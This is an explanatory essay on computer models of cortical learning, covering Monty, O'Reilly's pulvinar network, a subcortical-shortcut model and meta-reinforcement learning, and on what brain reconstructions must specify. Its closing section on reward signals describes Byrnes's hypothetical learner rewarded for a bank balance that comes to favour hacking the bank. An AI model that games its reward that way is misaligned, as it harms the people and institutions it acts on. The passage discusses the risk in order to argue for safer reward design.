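A working computer model shows that a set of parts and rules is enough to learn a task. Removing a part and retraining the model shows whether that model needs the part. Neither test shows how the brain learns the task, but a model that succeeds without a thalamus or striatum refutes the claim that the task cannot be learned without one. A program must also contain every learning step, including those that a theory assigns to a loop, so it matters where the programmer has put them.

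### Columns that recognize objects

Monty is the first software built on the Thousand Brains Theory. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could identify 77 simulated household objects and their orientations. Monty has learning modules modelled on cortical columns, sensor modules that process raw input, and a separate motor system that moves the sensors. Most of the tests used one learning module and one sensor that pivots like an eye. At each step, the learning module receives information about only one point on the object's surface: its location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves there, and features such as colour.

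During learning, the researchers gave Monty each object's identity and orientation. The module stored each feature at its location in a three-dimensional map of that object. Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning. To recognize an object later, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, each specifying an object, an orientation and a position on the surface. As the sensor moves, the evidence for each hypothesis rises or falls.

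Monty saw each object in 14 orientations before the tests.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar orientations, noisy input | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy input | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, noisy input, every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. The orientation errors cover only objects that Monty identified correctly. When Monty could not distinguish between several orientations of an object, the team used the one closest to the true orientation.

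Monty has no part called a thalamus, but it does perform the step that the second version of the theory assigns to the thalamus, correcting movements for the object's orientation. Suppose a module has learned a pan with its handle 20 centimetres to the right of the centre, and the pan is then rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The sensor moves 20 centimetres up from the centre and finds the handle. Under the hypothesis "quarter turn", the module rotates this movement back, which gives the stored location of the handle, and the evidence for the hypothesis rises. Under the hypothesis "not turned", the movement leads to empty space in the stored model, and the evidence falls. Monty's success therefore shows that software can make this correction inside the column. Because the correction was active in all of these tests, they do not show that a column could manage without it.

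#### Learning objects one after another

Monty also learned the 77 objects one at a time and forgot little about the earlier ones. According to complementary learning systems theory, the cortex needs replay from the hippocampus to learn this way without forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues gave the same sequence of objects to a vision transformer (a common type of image-recognition network) that had already trained on 14 million pictures, and it forgot the earlier objects.

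Monty avoids forgetting by giving each object its own map, so learning a new object leaves the others unchanged. This is similar to the pattern separation that the theory assigns to the hippocampus. But the computation needed to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned. Its memory grows too, but Leadholm and colleagues argue that this does not explain its success. After learning all the objects, Monty has about 4 million parameters, or stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million. They also cite an earlier model that resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory.

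Monty also learns from few examples. After one view of each object, it identified about 50% of them, while a transformer without earlier training identified about 30%. To make the comparison fairer, the team stopped Monty from moving around the objects and gave the transformer information about depth. But Monty starts with three-dimensional coordinates and a record of how its sensor moves, whereas the transformer has to learn geometry from pictures. Monty's advantage may come from this built-in knowledge as much as from its learning rule.

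#### What Monty leaves out

The team did remove one pathway, which carries signals from the learning module to the motor system about where to look next. With a sensor that followed surfaces like a fingertip, removing it lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 95.6% and raised the median number of steps to a confident answer from 28 to 30. The loss was small because the motor system was already built to follow curved edges.

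Leadholm and colleagues did not test moving objects, objects made up of other objects, actions that change the world, or learning without labels. They also left out learning from reward. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) set the much larger goal of eventually matching anything the neocortex can do, including language. They allow engineers to depart from biology where another solution works better, and Monty's object maps are explicit graphs instead of networks of neurons. Monty is therefore a better test of what columns could compute than of how neurons would do it.

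### A network with a simulated pulvinar

O'Reilly and colleagues built a large visual network to test their theory of the pulvinar. They showed it eight-frame films of 156 objects from 20 categories, such as cars, staplers and traffic cones. The objects moved and turned, and the simulated eye moved on every other frame. The network had to predict the next frame. It received no object labels, and its only error signal was the change on the simulated pulvinar from the predicted frame to the actual one.

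The highest layer of the network came to group the objects by overall shape: pyramid-like, tall, round, boxy or long. Thirty people judged how similar the objects were from blurred images like those the network received. They found objects in the same group more similar than objects in different groups, by 0.31 for these five groups but only 0.06 for the groups formed by a comparison network. O'Reilly and colleagues partly chose the five groups themselves, and when they let a program improve the grouping to fit the network's activity, two of the groups shrank to a single object each. The finding that the network and people both sort by broad shape is therefore more secure than the exact number of groups.

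#### What the comparisons changed

The comparison network had the same general layout but learned by ordinary backpropagation. The team also trained PredNet, an existing network based on predictive coding. Neither network developed groups that went much beyond the similarities already in the images.

The backpropagation network also made its predictions on a pulvinar layer, so this result is not evidence that the pulvinar made the difference. That network lacked two-way connections between layers, inhibitory competition between cells, and an additional Hebbian term in the learning rule. O'Reilly and colleagues think these features explain the result, but they have not established which of them matter.

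They also tested three separate changes to their own network: removing the pathway that tracks where objects are, weakening the Hebbian term by 20%, and giving the deep layers access to the current frame. Each change made the groups in the highest layer more like the similarities in the raw images. The third result is the most relevant to the thalamus, because it supports the theory's claim that predictions must be kept apart from current input.

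The pulvinar layer stayed in place in all three runs. Deleting it would reveal little, because the network would lose its only error signal. Moving the prediction and outcome to a layer within the simulated cortex would be more informative, because *Predictive learning*, a page on the website for O'Reilly's models, describes the pulvinar as effectively the output layer of a standard three-layer network.

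#### The spiking successor

O'Reilly's newer software, Axon, simulates neurons that communicate in discrete spikes, as real neurons do. According to *Predictive learning*, it has special layers for the layer 6 cells and for the pulvinar, but does not yet simulate the layer 5 cells whose bursts deliver the outcome. Instead, the program supplies the outcome in an idealized form. This builds in the timing that the theory needs, so Axon cannot show that real layer 5 cells would produce it.

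By July 2021, Axon could learn to categorize images of three-dimensional objects, though its developers had to add several mechanisms to cope with the noise from spikes. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Axon's *LVis MNIST TE16deg* reports a preliminary error rate of about 3%, compared with 0.23% for the best method it lists from about 2015. In both tests the network learned to name an image rather than predict the next one, so the results are better evidence about learning in spiking networks than about the pulvinar.

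O'Reilly writes that Axon has learned a wide range of challenging cognitive tasks, but gives no scores and does not compare Axon with a version that lacks the pulvinar. In December 2022, Axon had only initial versions of its prefrontal, basal ganglia and reward-learning components.

### A shortcut below the cortex

The network by Lee and colleagues adds a short subcortical route to a deep cortical hierarchy, as the shallow brain hypothesis suggests. The network was shown a horizontal or vertical bar, then two squares. It had to "look" at the brighter square after a horizontal bar and the darker one after a vertical bar.

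The cortical part received input from the whole screen, while the subcortical part responded only to the two squares. Motor cells combined both outputs and triggered a choice when their activity crossed a threshold. On trials that required choosing the darker square, the cortical part inhibited the subcortical part, which would otherwise have favoured the brighter square.

The model's accuracy was close to 100%. Its average response took 189 milliseconds when the brighter square was correct and 241 when the darker one was, close to the 179 and 231 measured in an earlier experiment. Lee and colleagues report that the subcortical part led the decision on easy trials and the cortical part on hard ones. That result is difficult to interpret because they define difficulty as the difference in brightness between the squares, and a larger difference should make the choice easier.

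They report no run without the subcortical route, but the trials in which the darker square was correct approximate one. On these trials, the cortical part silenced the subcortical route and still chose correctly. When the brighter square was correct, the cortical cells also favoured the correct side but reached the threshold later. The subcortical route therefore mainly saves time in this model.

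The subcortical part also has no influence on how the cortical part learns, because it sends its output to the motor cells and nothing back to the cortex. The pathway is therefore not a loop in the sense used here, though Lee and colleagues suggest adding two-way connections in future versions. They also wired by hand both the step that combines the bar with the brightness comparison and the inhibition of the shortcut, so the network doesn't explain how an animal learns when to override its first impulse.

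### Learning that continues after reward training stops

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) modelled a loop that does affect learning. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, they trained a recurrent network, whose cells feed activity back to one another, on series of related tasks. A reward prediction error, representing dopamine, changed the network's connections. In one task, the network repeatedly chose between two options with different probabilities of reward, and these probabilities changed between episodes.

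After training, the researchers froze all the connections. The network could still work out which option was better in each new episode, because its activity kept track of recent choices and rewards. For example, suppose the activity *h* of some cells represents an option's estimated payout, and the trained connections update it according to

*h*_new = *h* + 0.2 · (*r* − *h*)

where *r* is the latest reward. If *h* is 0.5 and a reward of 1 arrives, *h* rises to 0.6. The estimate has improved although no connection has changed.

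Freezing the connections removes dopamine's teaching role, so this model does include a comparison with and without it. The network needed the teaching signal to acquire a way of learning, but could then learn without that signal as long as it still received the rewards as input. If the prefrontal cortex works like this, blocking dopamine-driven plasticity in a well-trained animal should have little effect on how quickly it adapts to a new version of a familiar task.

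Wang and colleagues used the recurrent network to represent the prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. Their model separates only dopamine from the rest of the circuit, so it does not show that the prefrontal cortex could produce the result by itself.

### What language models show

Large language models, the most familiar systems trained by backpropagation, have no part labelled thalamus or striatum. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. *Predictive learning* stresses that this works on raw data, whereas earlier image-recognition networks needed people to label every picture. The target can be the next word or the next moment of experience.

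Language models show that a system can be highly capable without copies of the brain's loops. They are much weaker evidence that the brain's own algorithm runs in the cortex alone, because the software that trains them does several jobs that theories of the brain assign to other structures:

- It compares each prediction with the word that actually came next. In O'Reilly's theory, this job depends on the pulvinar.
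- It presents examples in mixed order. Leadholm and colleagues note that deep learning typically depends on this, and complementary learning systems theory gives the job to the hippocampus.
- It sets the learning rate, which the cortex may not set for itself.

Without its training software, a language model's connections would not change. A language model in training therefore resembles a cortex with engineered substitutes for its loops more than it resembles an isolated cortex. The substitutes can be simple, which suggests that some of the loops' contributions are easy to replace in software. But engineers can choose an algorithm that does not need a step the brain performs in the thalamus or striatum, so a language model that works without that step does not show that the brain could work without it.

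Researchers draw opposite conclusions about the cortex from language models. O'Reilly takes the models' success as support for backpropagation in the cortex. Leadholm and colleagues emphasize that these models train on orders of magnitude more language than any child hears, and that deep networks are prone to catastrophic interference. They take both points as reasons to look for a different algorithm.

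Children learn language from far less data than language models do, but it is unclear why. They may have a better learning rule, they may benefit from seeing and handling the things people talk about, or evolution may have given them a head start. The loops could also contribute. *Predictive learning* argues that language models prove people can learn language without explicit instruction or much innate knowledge. The models prove that such learning is possible from an enormous amount of text, but not from the much smaller amount of language a child gets.

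### Comparisons that would isolate a loop

A model can match behaviour without using the brain's mechanism. Lee and colleagues built two versions of the cortical part of their model, one a conventional image network trained by backpropagation and the other a predictive coding network with a local learning rule. Both solved the task and responded more slowly when the darker square was correct, so one cannot tell from these results alone which kind of learning produced them.

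The models being compared are rarely well matched. Monty and the transformer differ in size, input, built-in knowledge and learning rule, while O'Reilly's network differs from its backpropagation version in at least three features besides the way it calculates errors. O'Reilly and colleagues also tried many layouts before settling on one that worked, and a rival network might improve with similar effort. They ask readers not to judge their network by machine-learning scores, because the computation it needs limits its size. This is reasonable for a model of the brain, but it leaves open whether the same mechanism would be enough for much harder tasks.

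A better test would compare three versions of O'Reilly's network, with the same number of connections, the same films and the same amount of tuning. The first would keep the pulvinar layer. The second would show the prediction and outcome on a layer within the simulated cortex, while shielding the prediction from current input. The third would use the same cortical layer without the shielding. If the first two learned equally well and the third did worse, the network would need the shielding but not a separate thalamus. If only the first learned well, researchers could give the cortical layer the pulvinar's other properties one at a time, starting with its lack of connections between neighbouring cells, to find which one made the difference.

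## What a reconstruction would have to specify

A programmer who leaves the thalamus, basal ganglia or hippocampus out of a reconstruction of cortical learning must first decide what to put in its place. The replacement depends on the role of the omitted structure.

| Role of the loop | What the programmer has to specify | Possible example in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Format and rate of the input; level of background activity | First-order thalamus delivering vision |
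| Teaching | What the signal conveys, when it arrives, which connections it reaches and what triggers it | Dopamine or acetylcholine |
| Computing | What the structure receives, how it transforms this, what it returns and when, and how its own connections change | Higher-order thalamus, if it rotates its input |

The cortex itself needs a specification in every case. Byrnes lists four things that the genes must provide even if all of the cortex's knowledge comes from experience:

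- rules for changing connections
- rules for turning current input into output
- a large-scale wiring diagram
- settings such as learning rates, which may differ between areas, change with age, or change from moment to moment under the influence of acetylcholine

The wiring diagram may be the longest item in the specification, since a 2016 study that Byrnes cites distinguished 180 cortical areas. A programmer could copy much of the diagram from published anatomy. Byrnes doubts that all of it is necessary, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

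### One sequence under each role

Gavornik and Bear showed mice a sequence of four gratings. Mice with hippocampal damage did not learn the order of the gratings, but that result does not establish which role the hippocampus plays. As an illustration, suppose a programmer wants a network, far simpler than the visual cortex, to predict each grating from the one before.

Each picture, A, B, C or D, activates one cell, and the network keeps a trace of the previous picture. Connections change according to

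Δ*w* = ε · *x*_previous · (*y* − *ŷ*)

where *x*_previous is the trace, *y* is the activity that the current picture causes and *ŷ* is the activity that the network predicted. With ε = 0.1, the connection from A to B starts at 0 and reaches 0.1 after one viewing, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty.

If this rule is complete, other structures only have to supply the pictures. The programmer has to decide how many cells each picture activates, how long the picture lasts and what fills the pause between sequences. A trace that outlasted the grey screen between the mice's sequences would also link D to the A of the next sequence.

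Now suppose that connections can change only when acetylcholine is present. The rule becomes

Δ*w* = *m* · ε · *x*_previous · (*y* − *ŷ*)

where *m* is 1 when acetylcholine is present and 0 otherwise. If *m* is 1 only while B is on the screen, the connection from A to B strengthens. If the signal arrives one picture late, it coincides with C, and the connection from B to C strengthens instead.

The programmer also has to write the condition that turns *m* on. This takes one line of code if *m* turns on when a picture has just followed a grey screen, but if it turns on when a sequence has appeared before, the program needs a memory of earlier sequences. Producing *m* could then take more work than the cortical rule does.

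Real teaching signals may be more varied than a single *m*. An essay in Asterisk magazine notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which serve different compartments of the structure where flies learn associations. In songbirds, dopamine cells signal errors when a bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress those signals when it sings to a mate. A specification might therefore need separate signals for different areas and conditions for switching them off. The essay argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which training signals to use.

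A computing role requires more. Suppose we show the network two sequences equally often, A–B–C and D–B–E. The right prediction after B depends on the picture before it, but by then the network has only B in memory. Its connections from B to C and from B to E will both stay near 0.5, however long we train it.

A simulated hippocampus could solve this by giving "B after A" and "B after D" separate codes and sending them to the cortex. The unmodified cortical rule could then learn both predictions. In the earlier notation, the separate codes are G(*y*). The programmer has to specify how the hippocampus combines two pictures into one code, how quickly it learns to do so, and which cortical cells receive the result. The codes must also be stable, because if "B after A" gets a new code tomorrow, the cortical connections learned today will no longer apply.

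A programmer could instead give the cortical network a longer memory and cells that respond to combinations of pictures. The step would still be necessary, but it would now be part of the cortical algorithm.

### Testing parts separately or together

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have five candidate algorithms each for the cortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus. If they can test each part separately, they need at most 4 × 5 = 20 trials. If a candidate works only when the other three parts are also right, they may need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. If the signals between the parts are also uncertain, with two possible formats on each of the three loops, the number of combinations rises to 625 × 8 = 5,000.

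An error in one part of a reconstruction can make another part look wrong. O'Reilly's learning rule, for example, subtracts activity during the prediction from activity during the outcome, so it depends on the thalamus presenting the prediction first. If a simulated thalamus presents them in the opposite order, a connection that should grow by 0.016 shrinks by 0.016. A researcher who tested the correct cortical rule with this thalamus would see the network get worse and might reject the rule. A cortical rule that subtracted in the wrong direction would pass the same test because the two errors would cancel out.

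The search is much smaller if researchers know which signals pass between the parts, because they can feed a candidate cortex the right signals without simulating the structures that produce them. Suppose they know the signals that the cortex exchanges with the basal ganglia and hippocampus, but not those it exchanges with the thalamus. They have to test the cortex and thalamus together, which takes up to 25 trials, but can test the basal ganglia and hippocampus separately with 5 trials each, for a total of up to 35.

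Herbert Simon gave a more general reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. In such a system, each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over longer periods the other parts affect it only through their combined influence.

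Simon also showed how much detecting partial success can shorten a search. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 100 billion billion combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Similarly, if a candidate cortical rule learns something useful even with a poor model of the thalamus, researchers can tell they are making progress before they get the thalamus right.

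It is doubtful that the cortex and thalamus are nearly decomposable in this sense. When Guo and colleagues silenced the thalamus, firing in the frontal cortex collapsed within milliseconds. The cortex and striatum look easier to separate, at least over short periods, since firing rates in the visual cortex did not change when Neely and colleagues silenced the striatum. But the same silencing prevented learning over days of training, so researchers would still need to know what the striatum contributes.

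Researchers disagree about how much they can learn by studying the parts separately. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from participants in a workshop on neuroscience and AI. The biologist Bing Brunton writes that researchers can study parts of the nervous system in isolation and model them at different levels of detail. Carmen Amo Alonso, who works on control theory, believes that true artificial intelligence will require understanding how the full architecture works together. The two views are compatible if researchers study the parts separately but judge them by how they perform together. Brunton's group is connecting a model of the fruit fly's nervous system to a simulated body.

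### Where researchers draw the boundary

Byrnes includes the most structures. In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), Byrnes grouped the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum with the neocortex, on the grounds that they help it do its calculations. Byrnes now divides the brain by whether its parts "learn from scratch", meaning that they start out useless to the animal and become useful through experience. The parts that do include the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and make up over 90% of the human brain by volume.

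Byrnes removed the thalamus from this group in 2024 because it also does other things, but still thinks one of its main functions is to serve as part of the cortical learning algorithm. A reconstruction based on this view would therefore have to include the relevant parts of the thalamus as well as the cortex. The cerebellum may be optional, since people born without one can live independently and hold a job.

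Byrnes expects the learning rules to be simple because they have to exploit very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing their ancestors had to deal with, and Byrnes cannot see how a complicated set of special-purpose rules could have made that possible. The argument is reasonable for the rules themselves, but simple rules may still need complicated signals from elsewhere in the brain.

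Byrnes leaves open whether reverse-engineering the learning parts will take 5, 20 or 100 years. When pressed for a forecast, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could come earlier or later than that.

Hawkins and colleagues add the thalamus to their theory of cortical columns but leave out the striatum. They call the projections to the striatum "undoubtedly important" but outside the paper's scope, and they do not claim that the cortex can learn without them.

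In their account, if one column recognizes a logo and a higher column recognizes the cup it is printed on, the lower column sends up only the logo's identity, not its model of the logo. The higher column sends back which object to expect and where on that object the sensor should be. Such limited messages would make it easier to test columns separately.

Other parts of the specification are less complete. A programmer would need the missing details of how the thalamus compares the orientations of two objects, and would also need to know how the brain handles differences in size. For size, Hawkins and colleagues' best guess is that the thalamus changes the frequency of a rhythmic signal, which changes how fast a column updates its location.

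O'Reilly is the most confident that a sufficient theory of cortical learning already exists. In his account, a reconstruction has to include the higher-order thalamus, or something that presents predictions and outcomes in the same way. Elsewhere in the same paper he calls his theory the "most viable working hypothesis", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

O'Reilly's theory, even if it is right, does not fully specify the algorithm. It combines a slow learning rule with faster learning in the cortex's output cells, a division of labour he compares to that between cortex and hippocampus. A programmer could write the slow rule today, but would have to guess the target signal for the fast rule.

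Michael Berry, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, writes in a statement that Fellous and colleagues include that the neocortex works through "powerful reciprocal loops" with the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum, as well as connections between cortical areas. He proposes identifying the main computations of these small circuits and assuming that they repeat, with some variation, across brain areas. His first step was a model of loops between cortex and thalamus that accumulates evidence and plans movements.

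This approach keeps the idea of one repeated algorithm but allows the repeating unit to include a patch of thalamus. It is a plan for research, and Berry does not claim to have shown that every area uses the same loop. Unlike the list used here, his includes the cerebellum and leaves out the hippocampus, so researchers who agree that the loops matter may still disagree about which ones to rebuild.

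### Signals that shape what a system wants

Which brain structures a builder copies also affects safety. In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes calls the hypothalamus and brainstem the "Steering Subsystem", which is mostly hardwired and sends rewards and other teaching signals to the parts of the brain that learn. Human and squirrel cortex may run similar algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a human's might reward high social status. A cortex-only copy and one that includes reward signals would therefore differ in what they try to do, as well as in how hard they are to build.

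These signals enter the reward prediction error, δ, as *r*, the reward received. The striatum can learn from *r*, but it does not determine what counts as rewarding. Copying the striatum would let a machine acquire preferences but would not give it human ones, because the programmer would still have to choose *r*.

Byrnes's example is a reward for increasing a bank balance. Suppose a legitimate sale adds 1 to the balance and hacking the bank adds 10. If each ends the task and the system expected nothing from either, δ is 1 for the sale and 10 for the hack, so learning favours hacking. The reward would seem to work well in a weak system, which might never discover hacking, but would become dangerous once the system was capable enough to find it.

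Human rewards are harder to specify because many depend on learned concepts. The brainstem has no innate concept of a colleague or a debt, yet people feel ashamed in front of colleagues and worry about debts. In Asterisk's account, Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors solve this problem, and expects to find them mainly in the striatum and nearby structures. Each learns to predict one of the Steering Subsystem's signals, using activity elsewhere in the learning parts of the brain.

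An assessor for laughter, for example, might start with inputs from many cells and strengthen those that help it predict when the person will laugh. These cells might respond to tickling at first and to jokes later. The learned concept could then trigger the innate reaction. If this is right, a reconstruction without the striatum would lack an important link between concepts and rewards. Asterisk supports the general approach but notes that researchers are far from confirming its details.

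Byrnes sorts innate drives into three groups. Some may be necessary for general intelligence, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human language. Others are normal in humans but unnecessary for intelligence, including the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and compassion. The rest are found in no animal, such as an innate drive to increase a bank balance.

Byrnes predicts that developers will, by default, combine the first group with the third. Social instincts may be hard to reverse-engineer, and some people who lack the usual ones can still understand science and carry out elaborate plans, so a developer who cares only about capability would have little reason to include these instincts.

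Hawkins draws a more reassuring conclusion from a similar division of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". He debated AI risk with the podcaster Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about theDEBATE, reports that Hawkins accepted that AI carries risks but denied that they are existential. He argued that engineers would copy only the neocortex and leave out the older structures that drive people to seek food, sex and safety.

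Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but objects that developers will want machines that act, and will attach some source of goals to the cortical part. This objection is strong, and the newer theory by Hawkins and colleagues strengthens it, because in that theory every column has a motor output and generates movements to achieve a goal relative to its model of an object. The theory also leaves out the striatum, which many researchers think helps to choose between actions.

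Hawkins's position is more convincing for a system that only builds a model and answers questions about it. Zhong and colleagues' mice learned to distinguish textures without a reward, which suggests that some perceptual learning does not need a task-specific goal. Byrnes doubts that a system could reach general intelligence this way, and expects it to need curiosity early in training. Byrnes also suspects that curiosity alone would not be enough, because a curious system with nothing to direct its attention might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes thinks developers could probably switch curiosity off once the system had learned that seeking information is useful.

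This dispute matters less if developers reach general intelligence by a different route. Asterisk acknowledges that Byrnes's account of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety if large language models were sufficient.

If developers do build brain-like systems, the order in which researchers solve the parts could matter, because a team that worked out cortical learning first might have a powerful learner before anyone knew how to write a safe *r*. In the 2020 post, Byrnes therefore wanted researchers to reverse-engineer the algorithms of the brainstem and hypothalamus before those of the neocortex. Byrnes thought that a machine-learning expert could already program anything the first two do, given a description of which inputs produce which outputs. That description was missing, and fewer researchers were working on it than on the neocortex.
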